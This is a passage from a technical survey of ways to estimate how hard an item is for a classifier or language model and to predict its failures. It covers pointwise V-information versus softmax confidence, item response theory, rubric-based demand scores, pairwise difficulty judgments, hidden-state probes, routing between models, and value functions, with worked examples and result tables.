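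A third option is to train a second model to estimate the probability that the first assigns to the gold label. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019) does this for classifiers, using labels from the training set. With balanced classes, the logarithm of that probability differs from PVI only by a constant, so the method would also work for PVI. The training set is likely to be its weak point, because a network that has memorised most of its training labels will assign few of them a low probability, leaving the second model with few of the examples it most needs to learn from.

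### When PVI ranks inputs exactly as softmax does

Write ŷ for the class with the highest softmax probability. The PVI of the predicted label is

PVI(x → ŷ) = log₂ max_c g′[x](c) − log₂ g[∅](ŷ)

Suppose that g′ is the deployed classifier itself and that g gives all K labels the same probability. The second term is then −log₂ K for every input, so

PVI(x → ŷ) = log₂ K + log₂ max_c g′[x](c)

Neither the logarithm nor the constant shift changes the order of the probabilities, so PVI and the highest softmax probability rank inputs the same way. They therefore have the same AUROC and risk-coverage curve.

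Comparing PVI across tasks can be misleading, however. An answer with a probability of 0.9 among two balanced classes has a PVI of 0.85 bits, and so does an answer with a probability of 0.6 among three. If both models are well calibrated, the first answer has a 10% chance of being wrong and the second a 40% chance. PVI measures how much the input raised the answer's probability relative to its starting value, which is 1/2 with two balanced classes and 1/3 with three.

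When the K classes are balanced, averaging pointwise V-information over the labels, weighted by the model's probabilities, gives log₂ K minus the entropy of the output. With two classes, this average again ranks inputs in the same order as the top softmax probability. With three or more, it can separate inputs that have the same top probability but different entropy.

The equivalence does not hold when some classes are more common than others. Suppose 90% of a hospital's training scans are healthy and 10% show pneumonia. The last column of the table gives the chance that each answer is right at a second hospital, where half the patients have pneumonia but the scans within each class look the same as at the first.

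| Scan | Answer | Highest softmax probability | PVI of the predicted label | Chance of being right at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | healthy | 0.95 | 0.08 | 68% |
| B | pneumonia | 0.60 | 2.58 | 93% |
| C | healthy | 0.80 | −0.17 | 31% |

At the first hospital, if the classifier's probabilities are accurate, softmax gives the best possible order: A, C, B. PVI puts B first, even though the answer for B has a 40% chance of being wrong, because pneumonia is rare and the scan raised its probability sixfold. At the second hospital, PVI gives the right order and softmax does not. PVI divides by the old class frequencies, which is part of the standard correction for a change in class frequencies. Engineers who know the new frequencies can do better than PVI by applying the full correction, which also gives them a usable probability.

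The order can also change if g′ is not the deployed classifier. An engineer might fit a separate model to the classifier's internal features and use it to score the classifier's answer. If the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 and the separate model gives it 0.2, the PVI is low and the answer looks doubtful. The second model could catch some confident errors, much as another member of an ensemble could. The benefit comes from the second model rather than from the subtraction in PVI, which doesn't change the ranking when the classes are balanced.

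Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a classifier, divides all its raw class scores by the same number before the softmax. This never changes the predicted class, but with three or more classes it can change how inputs rank by top probability. For example, suppose a classifier gives one input probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, and another 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. At a temperature of 0.5, the top probabilities become 0.70 and 0.79, so the second input now ranks higher.

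### PVI as a confidence score for image classifiers

Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Pointwise Information Measures as Confidence Estimators in Deep Neural Networks*, tested PVI on standard image models and datasets. They applied it post hoc, which means that they left the classifier's design and training as they were, and compared it with two related measures. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the same log-ratio with the true probabilities in place of a model's:

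PMI(x; y) = log₂ ( p(y | x) / p(y) )

Pointwise sliced mutual information (PSI) is the single-instance form of a measure that the same three researchers had used in *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization* (2023). It projects the features onto many random lines and averages the information about the label along each line. For one instance and a random direction θ, this gives

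PSI(x; y) = E_θ [ log₂ ( p(y | θᵀx) / p(y) ) ]

PVI did better than PMI, PSI and existing post-hoc methods at failure prediction, which means ranking right answers above wrong ones. At calibration, it matched temperature-scaled softmax, already a strong method. In a differently worded abstract, Wongso and colleagues say slightly more cautiously that PVI outperformed or matched existing methods overall. They add that replacing the softmax outputs in other confidence methods with PVI improved those methods.

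Wongso and colleagues attribute the result to PVI having the most balanced trade-offs. They compared how the three measures respond to transformations of the data, how fast their estimates converge, and how sensitive they are to geometry, such as an instance's margin (its distance from the boundary between classes).

PMI does not change under any reversible transformation of the input, so an image has the same PMI after encryption. This invariance is useful in a theory of information, but it is a drawback in a confidence score because a classifier would fail on the encrypted image. PMI also does not depend on the margin when classes do not overlap. With two such classes of equal size, the correct label has a PMI of exactly 1 bit for every instance, however close it is to the boundary. A classifier's probabilities usually change gradually near the boundary, so PVI can differ between instances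 near the boundary and those far from it.

PMI is also hard to estimate, because almost every image is unique and researchers can't count how often each label occurs with it. They have to estimate p(y | x) with a model, and if that model is a classifier, the result is PVI for the classifier's family. PSI is easier to estimate because each projection has one dimension, but averaging over projections can weaken the signal. If one direction in ten separates the classes and gives 0.85 bits, and the other nine give nothing, the average is 0.085 bits.

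The result of any test like this depends heavily on which label is used to compute PVI. In a balanced two-class task, the gold label's PVI is positive exactly when the answer is right, so it would reach an AUROC of 1 even if the classifier's probabilities ranked its answers badly. Without the gold label, any gain over softmax on balanced data must come from a separately fitted g′, a change of scale that reorders inputs, or averaging over labels. A fair control would use the same g′ without the subtraction.

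The highest softmax probability is a hard baseline to beat. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) cites a large 2023 comparison in which it was the best confidence score across a wide range of datasets and networks. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) found that many popular methods for calibration and for detecting inputs unlike the training data were useless or harmful for predicting failures.

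Softmax confidence still leaves information unused. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) examines a vision model that represents each image by 768 numbers before its final layer. The highest softmax probability condenses these into one value, and small changes to the features leave that value essentially unchanged in all but one of 768 directions. When PVI is just a rescaled softmax probability, it is insensitive to the same 767 directions. A separate g′ fitted to the features might use some of what they contain, but it would not necessarily give a better ranking. In the same study, scores built directly on feature geometry and designed to detect unfamiliar inputs consistently did worse than softmax at failure prediction. A measure of how typical an image's features are of its class did add useful information to softmax.

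### Few-shot prompts instead of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning two copies of a large language model is expensive, and impossible for outsiders when the developer keeps the weights private. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, replaced the two fine-tuned models with two prompts to one model. The first contains a few example inputs with their labels, followed by the new input. The second contains the same labels with the inputs left blank. In-context PVI is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gives the label y after each prompt:

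C(x, y) = log₂ G[p′](y) − log₂ G[p](y)

G is the language model, p′ is the prompt with inputs, and p is the prompt without them. The researchers numbered the labels so each answer was a single token (a word or piece of a word). They tested models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on seven datasets, with three random sets of examples. The table shows the results for the largest model, a version of GPT-3. RTE is a small dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

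| Dataset | Overall accuracy | Accuracy, lowest fifth by PVI | Accuracy, highest fifth by PVI | Mean PVI, right answers | Mean PVI, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 72% | 0% | 100% | 1.16 | −7.68 |
| MultiNLI | 73% | 0% | 97% | 2.57 | −3.60 |
| RTE | 74% | 4% | 93% | 1.76 | −4.00 |
| SNLI | 67% | 0% | 99.7% | 2.51 | −4.77 |

The near-perfect separation again comes from using the gold label. GPT-3 got more than a quarter of the answers wrong on each dataset, so when the score depends on the correct answer's probability, the lowest fifth can easily be almost all errors. For a deployed system, the −7.68 bits for CoLA is more informative. It means that on a typical wrong answer, the sentence made the correct label about 200 times less probable than it was under the prompt without inputs. Many of these are likely to be confident errors, which would count as easy under the predicted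 label's PVI.

The highest fifth contains some errors because the prompt without inputs can give the correct label a very low probability. If the new input raises that label's probability from 0.05 to 0.4 in a two-class task, PVI is high, at 3 bits, but the model still answers with the other label.

A single in-context score is less reliable than one from fine-tuning. Scores computed with different sets of in-context examples had a median correlation of 0.71 and a mean of 0.55, and the correlation was below 0.3 in 23% of comparisons. An engineer deciding which answers to trust needs the individual scores, and average PVI can stay the same while the ranking of individual instances changes. This limits what can be concluded from the lack of a significant difference in average PVI between the sets, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign of stability.

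In-context PVI did worst with models below 7 billion parameters, where it mostly had a negative correlation with agreement among human annotators. Instances that people found clear therefore tended to count as hard. For GPT-3, the correlation was 0.22 on MultiNLI and 0.17 on SNLI, compared with 0.23 and 0.37 for fine-tuned BERT. Lu and colleagues recommend ordinary PVI for models small enough to fine-tune.

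They also used the hardest training instance from each class as the examples in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 71.8% to 73.8% on MultiNLI and from 67.0% to 69.8% on SNLI, but fell from 75.7% to 72.3% on CoLA. Mislabelling probably caused the fall, since the hardest CoLA sentence labelled "unacceptable" was "John wrote books", which is grammatical and had a PVI of −11.26 bits.

Scoring the model's own answer would make in-context PVI label-free for a new input, apart from the handful of labelled examples in the prompt. Lu and colleagues scored the dataset's labels, so they did not test how well this version detects errors. It would differ from softmax confidence more often than ordinary PVI does, because the model rarely gives every label the same probability when the prompt has no inputs. Suppose that, without inputs, it gives label 1 a probability of 0.8 and label 2 a probability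 of 0.2. An answer of 1 with probability 0.85 then has a PVI of 0.09 bits, and an answer of 2 with probability 0.6 has 1.58 bits, so PVI ranks the second answer as more reliable. This ranking is probably wrong if the 0.8 reflects how common label 1 really is. If the 0.8 is only the model's bias towards that token, the subtraction removes some of the bias and may improve the ranking. A few hundred labelled cases would show which applies.

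## Difficulty estimated from many models' answers

Item response theory comes from educational and psychological testing. It gives each test taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and fits both to a table of marked answers. When researchers apply it to AI, the test takers are models. The simplest version, the Rasch or one-parameter model, uses only the difference between the two numbers:

P(model j answers item i correctly) = σ(θ_j − b_i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_j − b_i)))

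Here θ_j is the ability of model j and b_i is the difficulty of item i. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The table gives the chances for three invented models and three invented items.

| Model | Ability | Item 1 (difficulty −1) | Item 2 (difficulty 0) | Item 3 (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| B | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
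| C | −1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

In practice, researchers estimate both abilities and difficulties from the marks. Suppose they already know these three abilities, and only model A gets a fourth item right. The best-fitting difficulty is about 0.80, where the three models' chances of a correct answer add up to 1, the number of correct answers. It would be the same if only model C had got the item right, because the formula uses only the number of correct answers.

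If every model answers every item, Rasch difficulty ranks items in the same order as the share of models that fail them. That share is also the simple version of Smith and colleagues' instance hardness. The Rasch formula helps when different models have answered different items, because it accounts for some items having been answered mostly by weak models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* prefers Rasch difficulty to failure rates for this reason. But on most of its benchmarks the same 12 models answered every item, so the two measures would rank items in nearly the same order.

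### A scale set by the group

Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty in the table doesn't change any of the chances, because the differences stay the same. The marks therefore don't determine where zero is, so researchers have to choose. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that abilities follow a standard normal distribution, which puts zero at the average model in the group.

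An item's difficulty then depends on which models are in that group. If researchers replaced the three models with three that were each 2 units more able, the fourth item's difficulty would fall from 0.80 to −1.20. Both numbers give the same prediction for any model whose ability is on the same scale as the difficulty. But difficulties from two studies can't be compared unless the studies have some models or items in common.

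### An item with no marked answers

The likelihood of a difficulty b is the product of the probabilities of the marks the item has received. A new item has no marks, so the likelihood is 1 for every b. Running the models on the item without marking their answers doesn't help, because each answer could be right or wrong, and the probabilities of the two, σ(θ − b) and 1 − σ(θ − b), add up to 1 for every b.

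The estimate therefore comes entirely from the prior, the distribution researchers assume before seeing any marks. Under a standard normal prior, every new item gets an estimated difficulty of 0, with a 95% range from about −2 to 2. Across that range, Model B's chance of success varies from 12% to 88%.

Placing a new item on the difficulty scale is easy when the models' answers can be marked. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* describes a procedure for writing test items of a chosen difficulty. The procedure keeps the models' abilities fixed, runs the models on each new item, marks their answers and fits only the item's difficulty, b. *RankLLM* (2026) replaces the Rasch formula with scores that pass between models and questions. A model's score rises when it answers a question correctly, and a question's difficulty score rises when models get it wrong. Tested with 30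 models and 35,550 questions, this method reached 90% agreement with human judgments and outperformed item response theory. Both methods require knowing which answers are correct, so neither works for an X-ray that no doctor has read.

### Predicting difficulty from the text

Truong and colleagues get around this by calculating each question's difficulty from its text instead of estimating each difficulty separately. They collected graded answers from 172 language models to 217,268 questions in 22 datasets. For each question, Llama-3-8B converted the text and a short description of its dataset into 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converted those into a difficulty. The formula's coefficients come from questions that models have already answered, but it can also be applied to questions that no model has answered.

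Truong and colleagues tested how well ability and difficulty together predict individual marks. With ordinary Rasch difficulties, the AUROC on held-out marks was 0.83. Difficulties predicted from text did about as well, both on the data used for fitting and on held-out data. More complex formulas, which also fit how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones or how easy its answer is to guess, did no better than Rasch.

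The held-out questions came from the same 22 datasets as the others, so the result doesn't show that the formula would work on a new kind of question. A related experiment predicted a model's ability from the amount of computation used to train it. The AUROC was 0.82 on models and questions left out of that fit, compared with 0.84 on those included. But the difficulties came from ordinary calibration, so the result is more informative about new models than about unanswered questions.

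Truong and colleagues suggest, but do not test, that difficulty may measure how far a question is from the text a model was trained on. If they are right, a difficulty formula fitted to one generation of models could become outdated when developers change the training data.

### Scoring what an item demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, gave each item a profile of scores instead of a single difficulty. They wrote 18 rubrics for the demands an item can make, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding other people's beliefs. Each rubric scores its demand from 0 to "5 or more". A 19th score measures how hard the answer is to guess. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks.

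For example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the item requires more of the second ability than the system has. The Rasch model would combine a surplus of one ability and a shortage of another into a single number, so the mismatch wouldn't be visible. The rubrics also define what each level means, so adding or removing other models doesn't shift the scale.

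For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest on that model's marked answers to predict from the 19 scores whether the model would answer correctly. They compared this method with a random forest that used averaged word embeddings (numerical representations of words) and with a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B fine-tuned on the questions. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted towards the more accurate of the 15 models.

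| Test items | Demand scores | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand scores ranked items no better than the fine-tuned model did, although they were better calibrated and took seconds to train on instead of 300 hours. They did have an advantage on unfamiliar material. The word embeddings did worse than chance on new benchmarks. For GPT-4o their AUROC was 0.398, which means they tended to rate the items it got wrong as safer than the items it got right. A predictor based on word embeddings probably learns which benchmarks are hard instead of what makes an item hard.

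The demand scores were also less accurate on new benchmarks, especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to missing combinations of demands in the training items and to a shortage of very hard items. The best models of early 2025 often succeeded even on level 5 items. Models have improved much since then, so the scales would need more levels at the top to separate the items they still get wrong.

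*Scales++* (2025), a later method for choosing small test sets, used 16 of the scales. GPT-4o rated each item from its prompt alone, so the rating needs no correct answer. Predicting the deployed model's success from these ratings still requires that model's marked answers to older items.

### Comparing items in pairs

A language model can also judge which of two items is harder, without anyone marking an answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, turn many such judgments into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

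P(item i is judged harder than item j) = σ(β_i − β_j)

This is the Rasch formula with a second item in place of the test taker. Adding a constant to every β again leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score is meaningful only relative to the other items' scores. Scoring a new input requires older items to compare it with, though these don't need labels.

On 1,876 algebra problems, the scores had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with human difficulty labels after about 36 comparisons per problem. Reversing 10% of the judgments at random lowered the correlation with the original scores by less than 6%. Ballon and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is robust to hallucination. It shows that random errors average out, but errors would not average out if a model always mistook long problems for hard ones, because it would make the same error in every comparison.

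The correlations are much lower when the difficulty being predicted is based on how real candidates performed. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used 667 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam and 528 from the exam for physician assistants. The best of six open-weight judges, Gemma 4 31B, picked the harder question in about 64% of all pairs and in more than 80% of the pairs whose true difficulties were furthest apart. With 10 to 15 comparisons per question, most models achieved about 95% of the correlation they reached with 40.

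| Predictor, on held-out questions | Doctors' exam (Spearman) | Physician assistants' exam (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Length, number of options and similar features | 0.228 | 0.100 |
| The same features with pairwise judgments | 0.425 | 0.450 |
| Best combination of all signals | 0.447 | 0.494 |
| One direct rating by Claude Opus 5 | 0.443 | 0.488 |

The best system in a 2024 competition on the doctors' questions worked from the text and reached only 0.25. Medical exam writers follow rules against needless length and accidental clues, so the wording reveals little about difficulty. Pairwise judgments were better than direct ratings by the same open-weight models, but a stronger model's direct ratings did about as well as the whole combination.

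Xiong and colleagues also had 13 models answer the questions. On the physician assistants' training questions, the probability of the correct option had a correlation of 0.386 with human difficulty. The entropy over the options and the gap between the top two options' probabilities, neither of which requires the correct answer, did about as well, with correlations of at least 0.384. However, these measures were compared with difficulty for the average candidate, not with whether a particular model's answer was right.

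### How the mix of items shapes a score

A benchmark score averages a model's success over the benchmark's items, so it depends on how difficult those items are. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* treats the benchmark as a distribution over difficulty in which each item counts equally. An example with two hypothetical models shows how much the distribution matters.

| Model | Success on easy items | Success on hard items | Score if 90% are easy | Score if 50% are easy |
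|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 62.5% |
| Y | 90% | 60% | 87% | 75% |

X leads on one test and Y on the other, though neither model has changed. The Rasch model rules out such a reversal, because it gives the more able model a better chance of answering each item correctly. The size of the lead still depends on the items. In the first table, model A leads model C by 38 percentage points on item 1, 46 on item 2 and 22 on item 3.

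The researchers prove that one model's lead over another on the benchmark can differ from its lead on a chosen mix of difficulties, such as the cases a hospital sees, by at most L × W. W is the average distance the benchmark items' difficulties would have to move to match that mix, and L is how fast the lead can change with difficulty. If the lead on the hospital's mix is larger than L × W, the benchmark ranks the two models correctly for that mix.

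They then estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. They had no real target, so they used an even spread of difficulties as the target. W was at least 0.10 on ten benchmarks, including MATH-500, a set of maths problems (0.164), and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions (0.157). Small tests can also miss whole ranges of difficulty. In AIME 2024, a maths competition with 30 problems, the five largest gaps between neighbouring items cover half the scale, so a model could improve within those gaps without its score changing.

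A model's average score is the same for every question, so its AUROC for predicting whether individual answers are correct is 0.5. Truong and colleagues used a model's results on 50 questions to predict which of 50 others it would answer correctly. Combining the model's Rasch ability with each question's Rasch difficulty gave an AUROC of 0.78, but they estimated the difficulties from other models' graded answers to those questions.

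### Hard for people and hard for models

An item's difficulty for people is a poor substitute for its difficulty for a model. An early sign of this came from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which compared six human measures of difficulty, including school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps, with one based on the losses of small language models. The correlations between the measures were fairly low. Yet by almost every measure, Llama-2-70b, the main model tested, was less accurate on harder items. The measures captured some of what made items hard for the model, but they often identified different items as hard.

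Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models and model variants to rate exam questions whose difficulty for students was known. The models saw the correct answers, but their ratings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.28 with student difficulty, and 0.13 on the medical licensing questions. The models' ratings agreed more with one another than with student difficulty. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44, though it was the best on the medical questions at 0.36. Claude Opus 5 later reached 0.443 on a subset of the medical questions, which suggests that such ratings are improving, although the prompts differed.

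Li and colleagues also fitted a Rasch model to the models' own scores on the questions. The resulting estimates matched the questions' difficulty for students even less well than the models' ratings did, because many questions that students found hard were easy for nearly all the models. A model's ratings also failed to predict which questions that same model would get wrong, with AUROC values close to 0.5.

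Prompting models to behave like weaker students may help estimate how hard questions are for people. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues found that open-source models were poor at judging the difficulty of maths questions directly, but that simulating classrooms of pupils with different abilities gave promising estimates. Li and colleagues found that using a single student role had inconsistent effects, but that averaging the ratings over all the roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35.

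*Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025) compared human disagreement about labels with the behaviour of 24 small versions of BERT and five models with about a billion parameters. On SNLI, label-free scores such as the models' average entropy correlated at 0.19 to 0.39 with the entropy of the annotators' labels. Scores that used the majority human label, such as the share of models that failed, correlated at 0.35 to 0.44. On MultiNLI, the label-free correlations were close to zero for the small models and no higher than 0.18 for the larger ones.

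Pooling models did not remove the problem of confident errors. Mickus and colleagues found that, among the items most models got wrong, difficulty scores computed without labels were negatively correlated with those computed with labels, so the items that looked easiest without labels tended to be the hardest when labels were used.

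## Reading difficulty from a language model's activations before it answers

A language model processes the whole question through its layers before it writes the first word of an answer. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers computed from that token and the ones before it. The last prompt token's hidden state can therefore reflect the entire question, and several research teams have trained probes to predict from it whether the answer will be right. Unlike difficulty estimates from item response theory, these predictions don't require answers from other models.

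### Fitting and using a probe

Fitting requires questions with known answers.

1. The model answers each question, once or several times, and engineers check its answers against the gold labels.
2. The engineers run each question through the model without letting it answer, and save the hidden state h at several layers and token positions.
3. For each layer and position, they fit weights w that predict the outcomes from h. If the outcome is simply right or wrong, the usual choice is logistic regression, P(correct) = σ(wᵀh).
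4. They keep the layer and position that predict best on a separate labelled set.

For a new question, they run the prompt through the model once and multiply h by the stored weights. This step doesn't use the correct label, other test items or generated text. It adds almost no computation, because the model has to process the prompt anyway.

The probe can make predictions without labels, but training it requires them. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used 7,500 labelled problems to fit and select probes for one maths dataset, MATH.

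A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the outcome. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that this does not establish whether the model uses that information.

### Difficulty for people and for the model

Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted probes to several definitions of difficulty:

- Human difficulty is an item-response score based on students' results.
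- Expected success rate is the chance that one sampled answer is right, estimated from 5 or 50 samples.
- Greedy success records whether the model is right when it always picks the most probable next token.
- Majority success records whether the most common of k sampled answers is right.
- Pass at k records whether at least one of k sampled answers is right.

The same question can be hard by one definition and easy by another. Suppose each sampled answer has a 30% chance of being right, and all the wrong answers agree with each other. With five samples, the majority is right only 16% of the time, but at least one answer is right 83% of the time. Engineers can also train a probe to predict something they can measure without an answer key, such as the length of the model's reasoning, as in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026).

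Lugoloobi and colleagues compared human difficulty with success rate using nearly 4,000 competition problems that secondary-school students had also attempted. The table gives Spearman correlations on held-out problems for two models. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model with three settings for how much it reasons. The word-frequency baseline uses only the words of the question.

| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
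|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Success rate, linear probe | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate, word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The probes predicted what students find hard much better than what the model itself gets wrong, and their correlation with the model's success rate fell as it reasoned for longer. Part of that fall probably comes from using Spearman correlation, because ties in the success rate lower the highest value it can reach. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B solves about 84% of these problems, so many have success rates at or near 100%. If it always solved 84% of the problems and never solved the rest, even a perfect ranking would reach a correlation of only √(3 × 0.84 × 0.16), or about 0.64. At low effort, where it solves 60%, the maximum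 would be 0.85.

AUROC doesn't have this limit. For majority success, the average AUROC over three maths datasets also fell, from 0.78 at low effort to 0.64 at high effort. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes success harder to predict, though the results for each dataset are less uniform. The average excludes the competition problems in the last row.

| Test problems | Low | Medium | High |
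|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| Competition problems from the first table | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

At high effort, the model got only two AIME problems wrong, so the figure of 0.375 depends on two errors. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77. Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that a small nonlinear network recovers much of the loss, averaging 0.76 at high effort. That gain depends on the same two AIME errors, since the network did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K. The decline on the competition problems is better evidence because that test set has 2,975 problems.

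On MATH, a probe of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B predicted both greedy and majority success with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with about 0.77 for word frequencies. The gap was smaller for pass at 5 on programming problems. A probe of one small coding model reached 0.91, against 0.86 for word frequencies, while a probe of a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than word frequencies (0.81 against 0.83). *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a wider margin, 0.881 against 0.657, but its baseline is prompt length, which is easier to beat.

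Human and model difficulty diverged as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more. The correlation between the probe's predictions of model difficulty and the human scores fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. At every level of reasoning effort, the probe predicted the model's failures better than human difficulty did. A probe fitted to the model's own results is therefore the better choice for predicting which questions it will get wrong, even though human difficulty is easier to predict.

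Lugoloobi and colleagues also argue that the length of the model's reasoning reflects how hard a problem is for people, rather than the model's own chance of failure. Their plots don't separate the two, because outputs were longer both on problems that people find harder and on problems that the model solved less often.

### Choosing which model answers

Routing sends each question to one of several models. Lugoloobi and colleagues fit a separate probe for each model i and send question x to the model with the highest value of

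p̂_i(x) − λĉ_i

where p̂_i is the predicted chance of success, ĉ_i is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose a cheap model has a predicted chance of 0.80 and a cost of 0.1, and an expensive one has 0.95 and 1. With λ = 0.1, the values are 0.79 and 0.85, so the expensive model answers. With λ = 0.2, they are 0.78 and 0.75, so the cheap one does.

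The pool contained two models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three effort levels. Each model's answer was the majority of five samples. These are the results on the MATH test set:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort, for everything | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort, for everything | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Probes, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
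| Probes, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Perfect knowledge of which models succeed | 95.7% | $6.37 |

In the main result, the probes match the high-effort model at 70% lower cost. In a version that also counts the cost of processing prompts, they reached 92.1% for $12.56. But using medium effort for every question already saves 71% and loses only 0.6 points of accuracy, so the probes themselves contribute much less than the 70% saving suggests. The result is more impressive at λ = 0, where the probes chose purely by predicted success and beat the best single model by a point at 29% lower cost. A ranking of questions by general difficulty could not have done this, because the router also has to predict which model will succeed where another fails.

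On AIME 2025, the router matched the best model's 28 correct answers out of 30 at about 35% lower cost. On GSM8K, the router helped little because one of the cheapest models was already as accurate as any other. Routing by agreement among sampled answers reached 92.4% on MATH but cost $77.88, because every model had to answer every question first.

### A value function over hidden states

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, train their probe on every step of an answer instead of only on the question. They treat generation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The state s_t consists of the hidden states so far and the latest token. The only reward comes when the answer ends, and it measures the answer's quality. The value of a state is the reward the model can expect from there:

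V(s_t) = γ E[V(s_{t+1})] before the end, and V(s_t) = Reward at the end

The discount γ can reduce the weight of later rewards. The value of the starting state, V(s_0), depends only on the question, and a low value means the question is hard for this model. Suppose γ = 1 and the model has a 60% chance of moving to a state with value 0.9 and a 40% chance of moving to one with value 0.2. Then V(s_0) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

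A two-layer network F estimates the value from the language model's last-layer hidden state at each token. Training reduces the squared difference between F(s_t) and γF(s_{t+1}), except at the last token, where the discounted reward replaces γF(s_{t+1}). One graded answer of 200 tokens provides 200 training steps. For a new question, F estimates the value from the prompt's hidden state alone.

Zhu and colleagues tested two models that accept images and text. They counted a question as easy if the model answered it correctly on all three attempts, and as hard otherwise. The table compares their method's AUROC with that of the best of five other methods, which included asking the model to rate the question's difficulty and checking whether its sampled answers agreed.

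| Dataset | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, value function | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, best other | InternVL3-8B, value function | InternVL3-8B, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| ScienceQA | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| MathVista | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| StrategyQA | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

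The method did best on MMBench and ScienceQA, which mix many kinds of question, and barely beat the alternatives on GSM8K, where the questions are all of one kind. It may partly be learning which kinds of question are hard for the model, much as the word-embedding predictors in Zhou and colleagues' study probably learned which benchmarks were hard.

None of the five alternatives was a probe trained directly on the prompt's hidden state, so the comparison shows that the hidden state is useful, but not that the Markov chain adds anything to a simpler probe. If γ = 1 and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, V(s_0) is the expected success rate that Lugoloobi and colleagues predict with a linear formula. If γ is below 1, a longer answer gets a lower value even when it is just as likely to be right.

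Zhu and colleagues then used the scores to decide when to spend more computation. They generated one answer for easy questions, and ten samples or five rounds of revision for hard ones. On the three image datasets they tested, this gave higher accuracy than the other difficulty estimates did, with a similar number of tokens or fewer. They also tried open-ended tasks, where another model's rating of each response replaced the gold label. The AUROC on these tasks ranged from 0.75 to 0.92, but it measures agreement with the rating model.

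### Easy problems with high entropy

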